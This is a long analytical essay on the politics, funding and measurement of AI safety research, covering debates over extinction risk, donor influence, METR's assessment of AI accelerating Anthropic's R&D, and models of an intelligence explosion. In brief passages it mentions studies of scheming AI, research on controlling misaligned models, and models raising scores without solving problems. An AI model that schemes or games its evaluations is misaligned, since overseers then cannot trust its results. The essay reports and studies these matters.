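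The clearest sign of neglect is in the companies' safety frameworks, which commit them to act if a model becomes too dangerous. Silva and Oduro report that most of these frameworks, though not Nvidia's or Cohere's, have thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for discrimination. This doesn't show that worry about catastrophe caused the omission, because companies without that worry might have published no thresholds at all. Silva and Oduro also found that none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its abstract. They acknowledge that their definitions put most research on social bias under ethics, so they checked separately how papers described racial harm. Of 254 papers focused on race, only 3 described racial harm in the language of safety.

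*What Is AI Safety?* (2025), which Kirk-Giannini co-wrote, says that many safety researchers would probably accept a simple definition of their field as research aimed at preventing harm from AI. In practice they often treat work on some of those harms as marginal. Where they draw the boundary affects what the field prioritizes.

Whether attention to extinction is a distraction depends on how likely extinction is. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's 5% will want governments to spend considerable time on it, even if other work gets less, while someone who puts the chance at one in a million will think almost any time wasted. The distraction complaint therefore can't refute the singularity argument, because it assumes that the argument is weak. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, made the reverse mistake when an interviewer asked him about present dangers such as biometric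 surveillance. He answered that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter." That is true however small the chance of extinction, so it doesn't help us decide how to divide our attention.

### Do the companies gain?

Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the most direct version of the charge that extinction talk serves industry in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, published by AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making. He compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which delayed regulation by asking for more research into the harm they were doing. He argues that AI executives achieve the same delay by pointing to a much larger future harm that they say only they can prevent. His evidence is mostly about timing. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse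 of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023, the president of the European Commission repeated the companies' warning about extinction and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules they had helped to design. Elon Musk and other executives had called for a moratorium that March, but none of them observed it.

The timing fits Kayser-Bril's account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that officials changed their minds about what AI could do after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Historians know what the tobacco companies intended because the companies' internal papers became public, and Kayser-Bril has no such papers. He thinks a secret agreement is unlikely and suggests that executives simply noticed how well the story worked. The worry also predates the products. Good was writing about control in the 1960s, and Open Philanthropy adopted the cause in 2016, so company publicity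 could explain why the idea spread but not where it came from.

A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer, for *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that the company's bar for publishing claims about how good AI will be was "much, much lower" than its bar for discussing the downsides. Another former employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for unflattering implications. This is some evidence against the view that AI companies use danger as advertising, since a company that saw danger as its best advertisement would presumably make it easier to publish about. But executives could still gain from vague public warnings while their staff held back specific findings, which is roughly what Transformer accuses them of.

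In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres blame an ideology more than a business strategy for the push to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-level ability across most tasks. The acronym comes from the initials of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they group together. They argue that the push to build AGI descends from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. In their view, the AGI movement kept many of the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes, and its members talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid being held accountable. They would prefer researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can test properly.

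Gebru and Torres use intellectual history, and some of the links they draw are real, since several early writers on the singularity were transhumanists. Ozy Brennan's reply, *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. The label covers both people who want to build superintelligence quickly and people who want to stop it. The history of the idea of intelligence also matters less to the singularity argument than it might seem, because Chalmers showed that an intelligence explosion requires only an ability to design machines that grows in proportion to itself, not a single quantity called intelligence. Grba's *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) goes further than Gebru and Torres and accuses institutes that study AI hazards of helping the industry spread speculation, but it is a critical reading of the institutes' work and does not test their influence.

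The dispute over licensing best shows how regulation might help the companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime, so it would entrench existing monopolies. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden only the companies rich enough to build them, which would help everyone else. Each could be right, depending on the rule. A $10 million licence would take 0.1% of a $10 billion budget but 20% of a $50 million one. If only the largest models need a licence, a start-up pays nothing until it tries to build one, and then it pays the same as its rivals. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, publicly opposed licensing because it looked like "picking winners". Critics also pointed out that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, though he said any returns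 would go to his philanthropy.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI, made almost the opposite accusation in November 2025. Eva Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" backed by $1 billion. He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who mapped hundreds of organisations and traced much of their money to a few donors, chiefly Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. As evidence of the effect on the public, he cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

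The map is reasonable evidence that a few donors are very important, though Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, objected that groups can use similar language without coordinating. The poll is poor evidence of their influence, because China and the United States differ in many ways besides their AI charities. If donors had manufactured the distrust, it should centre on the dangers they paid to publicise, but Hoes and Gilardi's participants worried more about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who want the public to push for regulation, tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They concluded that campaigns about extinction had not produced lasting mobilisation, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

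Sacks thinks the donors are hurting the AI industry, while Kayser-Bril thinks their story protects it. They can't both be right about the industry as a whole, but a venture capitalist and a critic of monopolies would both object to a rule that burdens start-ups more than established companies.

### Reviewing their own work

Universities expect researchers to submit their work to anonymous reviewers who may dislike it, but much AI safety research appears first on preprint servers, company websites or LessWrong, a forum popular with the rationalist community. The AI Alignment Forum, LessWrong's more selective sister site, admits people whom existing members trust, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. In 2023, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, described asking safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at the usual conferences.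 He said they answered that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy.

Transformer describes several problems. Researchers in Berkeley, San Francisco and London often share offices, friends and funders, and may mistake agreement for truth. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability "reinvent" existing methods. A group of researchers warned that studies of scheming AI could repeat the mistakes of the 1970s, when scientists who hoped that apes could learn language read too much into the apes' behavior. Researchers who already expect AI to go rogue may be too quick to see it happening.

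The defence of publishing without formal review is mainly that it is faster and that formal review is flawed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world." Formal review in computer science also works badly, as overworked reviewers increasingly hand papers to ChatGPT. Forum discussion can be quick and detailed. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum caught the misplaced decimal point in *Rebooting the Singularity*.

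That example is a fair defence of the forums as a way of catching errors. It is a weaker answer to the concern about shared assumptions, since people who agree on a premise are unlikely to ask for evidence of it. Someone could settle the matter by sending a sample of influential forum posts to outside experts and comparing the faults they find with those the commenters found. The critics have so far offered examples but no such comparison.

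Related research has measured how seldom AI safety and ethics specialists work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences by keyword and mapped who had written with whom. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within the same field. A safety researcher could reach an ethics researcher within five co-authorship links in 16.9% of cases, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random.

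Roytburg and Miller's most striking claim is that a handful of people connect the safety and ethics fields. The top 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two groups, but shuffling the labels still gives 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from how co-authorship works. About half of the authors in the network used both safety and ethics vocabulary in their papers. Roytburg and Miller did not compare the gap between the fields with the gaps between other neighbouring specialities, which may be just as large. Co-authorship is also weak evidence of whether people read each other's work.

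Some engineers, in turn, think that ethicists' calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a system. Roytburg and Miller suggest joint tests, such as whether a model can resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and treat different groups fairly at the same time.

### A hard case and some rival donors

Thorstad first circulated *Against the singularity hypothesis* as a working paper of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which studied effective altruism's central question, how to do the most good. That counts against the simple view that the movement's institutions publish only work that supports its views. It is not clear how much of the institute's money came from donors to AI safety, so the case doesn't prove that those donors were funding their own critic. In 2024, Thorstad went on to argue on his blog that attention to existential risk threatens to distract from present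 harms.

Transformer is a clearer example. In its article on insularity, it discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder and names that funder as part of the problem. Such cases show that the largest donor tolerates some criticism, but not how many critics never applied for a grant.

Sponsors of other AI research have interests too. Facebook gave $7.5 million in 2019 to set up an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich. Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. That was a more direct use of a funder's power than anything critics have documented at Open Philanthropy. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that papers from the big AI companies attract far more citations on average than those from leading universities, and that the companies are even more dominant in research on safety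 and reliability. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, who argue against defining the field by existential risk, got their main support from Schmidt Sciences, a foundation set up by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife. Venkatasubramanian thought Schmidt and Open Philanthropy were using "the same playbook" to build influence in Washington.

Raji complained in 2023 that groups concerned with civil rights were much less well funded and organised than Open Philanthropy's network. That has begun to change. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and the Omidyar Network, launched Humanity AI, a coalition that plans to spend $500 million over five years on the effects of AI on areas such as work, education and democracy. That is about $100 million a year, close to what Open Philanthropy and Tallinn together gave for AI risk and related work in 2023. The Omidyar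 Network's money comes from eBay's founder, so technology fortunes fund both sides. Humanity AI's donors will also choose which questions researchers ask.

None of this decides whether the singularity argument is sound. Even if Thorstad's salary had come entirely from Open Philanthropy, or entirely from one of its opponents, the number of researchers needed to double chip density would still have risen eighteen-fold, and the effort for each added transistor would still have fallen. Anyone can check both claims. Likewise, the validity of the power-seeking theorems does not depend on whether Berkeley's centre supported some of their authors.

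Funding matters more where readers have to rely on someone's judgement. Carlsmith's estimate of a 40% chance that humans permanently lose power can't be checked like a proof, and only a few outsiders have seen the unredacted evidence behind METR's reviews of Anthropic. In such cases it makes sense to ask who paid and to look for an estimate from someone with the opposite incentive.

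## 2025 to 2026: measuring whether AI speeds up its own development

Thorstad and his critics had to rely on the history of chips, chess and crop yields to argue about self-improving AI, because AI was doing very little AI research at the time. By 2026, AI companies were using their models to build the next ones and publishing figures about it. Because these companies also sell the models, their figures are most reliable where an outsider has checked them.

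### What Claude does at Anthropic

Anthropic has published the most detail. In June 2026 it reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

Anthropic also gives each new model the same test, in which it must speed up code that trains a small AI system without breaking the code. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

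In a less restricted test, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models. Agents that can try many ideas are well suited to problems with a clear score, which much research lacks.

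Anthropic thinks people are still better than Claude at choosing what to work on. To track this, its staff found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. They showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether Claude's next step was better than the researcher's. The best model won 51% of the comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when they had chosen badly. The improvement between models is more informative, although the judge was also a Claude model.

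Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader index in September 2026, using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI works entirely alone). At level 4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude had reached level 4 on 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but had not reached level 5 on any of it. Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to assess its own work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

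### How much faster is the company?

An engineer who produces eight times as much code is probably not doing eight times as much research. Thomas Kwa, giving a personal view that some colleagues at METR dispute, argues that people can use only so much more code. Suppose engineers once spent half their time on code, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If AI wrote all the code instantly, the engineers could finish only twice as many projects, containing twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that AI has sped up the other work too, or that much of the new code would not have been worth writing before. Some of it certainly fits the second explanation. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says the eightfold figure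 almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Asking people how much faster they work isn't reliable either. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. By October, informal polls on the company's chat system gave an average of about 12 times for those using the best internal model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

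METR had a good reason to distrust such answers. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes a trial that METR ran in spring 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. They listed 246 tasks from their own work, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the programmers believed it had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the trial is weak evidence about speed in 2026, but it shows that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) also criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

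The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR studied Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. Anthropic combines its models' scores on many tests into a single index. Since October 2025, that index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

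METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone made Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. That is far less than 12 times, presumably because a researcher who finishes one part of the job sooner still has to wait for the other parts.

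The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Readers have to take much of the assessment on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their models. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, even though the company might have had reason to overstate it, because it was about to sell shares and investors like rapid progress.

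### Time horizons

METR also measures the time horizons of models from many companies. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which the model's chance of success falls to 50%. METR hired programmers and timed them on a set of tasks, which the models also attempt. One task, described by the newsletter Understanding AI, is to speed up a financial trading simulator by rewriting part of it for graphics chips, which took people about eight hours.

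METR uses time horizons to compare models that no single test could. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of about two seconds, and GPT-5, released in 2025, had one of about three hours. The longest time horizon doubled every 196 days on average between 2019 and 2025, and has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026, and METR estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. That is about the most the test can measure, because METR has too few longer tasks.

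A 50% success rate is low for real work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's time horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but 27 minutes at 80%.

Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praised the care METR took over its tasks but called the premise flawed. He thought it strange to measure how hard a task is for a machine by how long it takes a person. Some tasks that take a person a second are hard for AI, and some that take a person much longer are easy for it. This is a good reason not to read a time horizon of 16 hours as the ability to do any 16-hour job. It's a weaker objection to the trend, since time horizons measured on the same scale, with the same kind of tasks, doubled at a fairly steady rate for years. Ord argues that even an AI with an infinite time horizon, which would be perfectly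 reliable at the kinds of task in the test, might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, uses an estimate that attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power. The trend could therefore speed up for years because companies were buying more chips, even if AI systems weren't helping with the research.

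### Why a faster researcher is not yet a loop

If AI makes a company twice as fast and the effect stops there, ten years of progress take five. In a software intelligence explosion, each improvement would have to produce enough extra AI research to make the next one arrive sooner, even with the same chips and staff. Anthropic's staff and computing power were also changing during its speed-up, so we can't tell from it whether progress would keep accelerating if both stayed fixed.

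Researchers usually answer this by estimating the *return* to software research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. In the economists' growth model described earlier, the return is $L/B$, so progress accelerates when it is above 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought estimated it in 2025 by comparing how fast efficiency had improved in several areas of AI with how fast research effort had grown. Their estimates, which assumed that AI already did all the research, ran from 1 to 4.

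Tadepalli lists other estimates. Ege Erdil and colleagues found a return of 0.83 for computer chess, which implies that progress would slow. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models.

Tadepalli objects that in these models, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and that is hard to believe. Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks, some of which AI can't do at all, and distinguishes two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

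Efficiency alone isn't enough, because people become the bottleneck. If AI does a share $\alpha$ of the tasks and AI labour is unlimited, total research can rise to at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

times what the people could do alone. Here $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, is how easily extra work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another. If $\sigma$ is 0, AI that does 90% of the tasks can speed up research at most tenfold, which is the bottleneck argument that Thorstad used. Tadepalli's preferred value is 0.61, and with that the limit is about 370-fold. The limit is therefore much looser than Thorstad's version suggests, but it is still a limit unless $\alpha$ keeps rising.

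Capability alone isn't enough either. If AI learns to do more tasks but needs as much computing power to run as before, the company has to spread the same chips over more work. Progress then slows because the number of AI researchers stays the same while ideas get harder to find.

### Two conditions and a coin toss

An explosion in this model needs both kinds of progress to outpace the growth in research effort:

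$$r_E = \frac{g_E}{g_R} > 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_C = \frac{k\,s\,g_H}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R} > 1$$

The first is the efficiency condition. Efficiency has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year ($g_E = 0.92$), and research staff by a factor of about 2.4 ($g_R = 0.86$). Dividing $g_E$ by $g_R$ gives a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

The second condition is about capability, which nobody can observe directly because no one has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. The time horizon grows at a rate $g_H$ of 1.93, and the share of that growth due to software, $s$, is 46%. The number $k$ describes how quickly long tasks become rare. At Tadepalli's value of 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. If people were doing half the work, one doubling would leave them with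 20% and a second with 8%. The capability return is 3.45, well above 1.

This result is less secure than it looks because Tadepalli estimated $k$ from 96 tasks that METR built for its own test. The work of AI researchers may include a much larger share of long projects, which would mean a lower $k$ and make the remaining work harder to automate.

To allow for such doubts, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with a different plausible set of inputs. The efficiency return was between 0.45 and 2.52 in 95% of them, and the capability return between 0.60 and 8.22. The median capability return was only 2.01, because many of the plausible values for $k$ and $\sigma$ are lower than the preferred ones. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. In another 37%, AI took over tasks fast enough but did not get cheap enough to run. In 7%, AI got cheap enough to run but did not take over tasks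 fast enough, and in the last 7% both conditions failed.

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the input ranges chosen. The main result is that nobody knows how fast AI is getting cheaper to run. One of his sources, which tracks the falling price of open models at a fixed level of performance, gives a growth rate of 1.17. Another, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, gives 0.09. Used alone, the first would make the efficiency return 1.36 and the second 0.10. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the slowest fifth.

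An explosion in the model can also be very mild. The table shows how long ten doublings of efficiency, a thousandfold rise, would take at different returns. Like the earlier tables, it assumes that AI does all the research, $L$ is 0.75 and the first doubling takes a year.

| Return | Where the figure comes from | Time for a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Bottom of Tadepalli's range | About 650 years |
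| 0.83 | Erdil and colleagues, chess | 17 years |
| 1 | The threshold | 10 years |
| 1.07 | Tadepalli's central estimate | 8.6 years |
| 1.89 | Ho and Whitfill, language models | 4.2 years |
| 2.52 | Top of Tadepalli's range | 3.6 years |
| 4 | Top of Eth and Davidson's range | 3.0 years |

With returns of 1.07, progress accelerates and in the equations eventually becomes infinite, but for a decade it would look much like ordinary exponential growth. So the 49% includes some explosions that would give people years to respond. The dangerous cases have returns near 2 or above.

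### The chips that the model leaves out

Tadepalli counts only the chips that run AI researchers. A laboratory also needs chips to train its next model and to run experiments, and Tadepalli names experiments as one of the biggest potential obstacles to an explosion. A million new AI researchers would be of limited use if they all had to wait for the same chips to run their experiments.

As a rough illustration, if computing power for experiments counts for half of the research effort and has grown fourfold a year alongside the staff, total effort has grown by a factor of about 3.1 a year, not 2.4. The efficiency return then falls from 1.07 to 0.82. With a fixed stock of chips, only the other half of the effort can grow, which halves the return to 0.41. The fourfold growth and the equal weights are invented, but any substantial role for experiments lowers the return.

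There are two main replies. The first is that more researchers can make up for fewer chips, for example by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. Estimates of how well this works range from not at all to quite easily, so they don't settle much. The second is that better software lets the same chips run more experiments, for instance if Claude can make training code run 52 times as fast. This reply seems stronger, but it depends on the results of small experiments holding at full scale, and the agents' results on supervising a stronger model didn't transfer cleanly.

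METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and saw no evidence of a significant one in algorithms, data, training or experiments over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its view had changed several times as it got more information. The finding is also about a company that is still adding chips, whereas a software explosion has to continue without new ones.

Anthropic argues that a lack of good judgement won't hold AI back much, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. That may be true, but if research is mostly trial and error, how fast it goes depends on how many trials a company can run, which makes chips more important. Anthropic lists the supply of chips and electricity among the things that could stall progress.

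Tadepalli's model also leaves out some things that favour an explosion. It can represent AI that chooses research directions better than any human only as a gain in efficiency. And it assumes people always keep some of the tasks, so it can't describe what happens if AI takes over all of them.

### How short can a round get?

In Tadepalli's equations, any explosion ends in a singularity. The equations treat feedback as instantaneous, so Ord's objection to the hyperbola applies to them too. Ord's August 2026 paper also proves exactly what a singularity requires when improvement happens in rounds.

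Let $T_n$ be the length of round $n$ and $\Delta A_n$ the capability it adds. There is a singularity exactly when

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n \text{ is finite} \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n \text{ is infinite}$$

The first condition means that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, and the second means that the total gain has no upper limit. The table compares two hypothetical AIs that both start with a capability of 1. The first AI takes six months per round, and each round multiplies its capability by ten. The second AI also takes six months for its first round, but each later round takes half as long as the one before. Each round adds only 1 to its capability.

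| Month | Fixed rounds, tenfold gains | Halving rounds, gains of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 10 | 2 |
| 9 | 10 | 3 |
| 10.5 | 10 | 4 |
| 12 | 100 | infinite |
| 24 | 10,000 | no value |

The first AI gains far more from each round, but only the second reaches a singularity. If rounds stay the same length, no gain per round is large enough to produce one. Rounds that shrink too slowly don't produce one either. If the second round takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on, the total time has no limit.

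Ord doubts that rounds could become arbitrarily short, so his model by default produces growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity, a pattern that hardly ever occurs in the economists' equations. Suppose capability grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third, and so on. Someone using the economists' equations would conclude that a singularity was coming, but capability would stay finite at every date.

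This is not very reassuring, because capability would be about 310 times as high after 12 months of such growth. Even fixed one-week rounds that each add 10% would raise capability 142-fold in a year. Ord's result implies that we should look at how long each round takes and how much it adds, rather than for a date when the curve becomes infinite. He suggests that governments might require companies to report how long their rounds take. He also warns that no stretch of past data can show whether growth will explode, so METR's finding that progress has doubled in speed doesn't settle the question.

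### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 expressed some scepticism about explosive growth on technical grounds. Eleven mentioned computing power as a limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty would be telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce plenty of both.

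People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected large obstacles. One explanation is that company researchers see the newest systems and have watched earlier doubts turn out wrong. Another is that people who already believe in that path join AI companies, and the companies want to impress investors. Academics face pressure too, and one PhD student said that anyone who raises the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

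We can't infer from this sample how common these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some found by searching for papers on the intelligence explosion and others through personal contacts, and those who agreed to talk had probably thought about the subject more than most. The interviews are better evidence of the reasons people give for their views. Since then, AI has improved very quickly at coding and running experiments, as the optimists expected. There is less new evidence on whether AI can choose good problems.

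Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, said in May 2026 that there was a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher that can advance its own field by March 2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's index, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. Mowshowitz thinks METR's findings put the world several months ahead of the timeline in AI 2027, a scenario of an intelligence explosion. He notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

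Todd's extrapolation is the easiest to question. The share of work that Claude leads went from under 1% to 26% in about six months, but companies usually automate the easy parts of a job first, and the index can't exceed 100%, so its growth must eventually slow. According to McCandlish's summary in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

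These are also forecasts of automation, which is different from an intelligence explosion. If the return to software research is below 1, each improvement would take longer than the last, even if an AI designed and trained all its successors without human help. If the return is near 2, progress could keep accelerating even while people still chose the problems.

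## 2025 to 2026: larger grants and the arrival of AI company wealth

Forecasts of automated AI research have already led to larger grants. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* and cover technical research, security and training people for the field.

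Even Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, had not counted on this. In his *2025 Letter from the CEO*, published in March 2026, he warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because starting new organisations takes a lot of staff time and produces results later.

One of the funder's two main reasons for hurrying is that transformative AI may arrive within a few years. The head of its AI safety grantmaking cites rapid progress in capabilities, AI that writes software on its own, the revenue of AI companies and personal experience with the tools. Each year, Berger had expected progress to slow, and he found that people with short timelines had predicted better than he had. He also noted that bubbles form when people extrapolate from recent growth, which is a fair warning here because the forecast rests partly on revenue.

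The other reason for the increase is that Coefficient Giving expects rich new donors and wants the field to be ready for them, although their donations may not arrive. An organisation that gets money now has time to hire people and make plans, so it can use a larger sum well in two years.

Decisions have become faster too. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides its main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants over $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI that may be misaligned, is due to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI $68 million over three.

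### The grant to Resolution

The largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. According to Resolution, $108 million is certain and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. The $108 million alone is about five times what Open Philanthropy gave Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute over the institute's lifetime. The grant process took six weeks.

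Resolution plans to study alignment through mathematical theory and careful experiments, with AI doing much of the work. It argues that the best models can now make real progress on theory, and that theory offers better checks than experiments that chase a score. A proof can be checked for validity, whereas a model can raise a score without solving the underlying problem. Resolution says its work will either make people more confident that alignment works or find out why it is hard. Finding out why it is hard would also be useful, because it would bear directly on the claim that a superintelligent system's goals would differ from ours.

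### The other funders, and why the totals disagree

| Funder | Main source of money | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | Over $60 million | About $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | None | About $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Its own investments | $30 million | $100 million |
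| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $20–40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | About $20 million |
| UK Alignment Project | UK government and partners | £15 million at launch | £27 million in total |

Some of the 2026 figures are little more than guesses. Longview's total rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, and doubling that increase gives about $350 million for the full year. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is a rough share of the $1 billion or more it plans to give to all causes in 2026. Its "AI resilience" programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so a strict definition of AI safety would give a smaller number.

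Nobody should add up the columns, because some money appears twice. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, for example, which makes grants of its own.

Estimates of a single funder's giving also differ, mostly because people count different things. Coefficient Giving's technical research grants alone came to $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, less than half of its wider totals. Adding up the public grants in two of its funds gives about $400 million for 2025. Epoch's $68 million all belongs to 2026 if we count commitments, but comes to about $23 million a year if we count spending. Resolution's grant is worth $108 million or $160 million, depending on how we treat its conditions.

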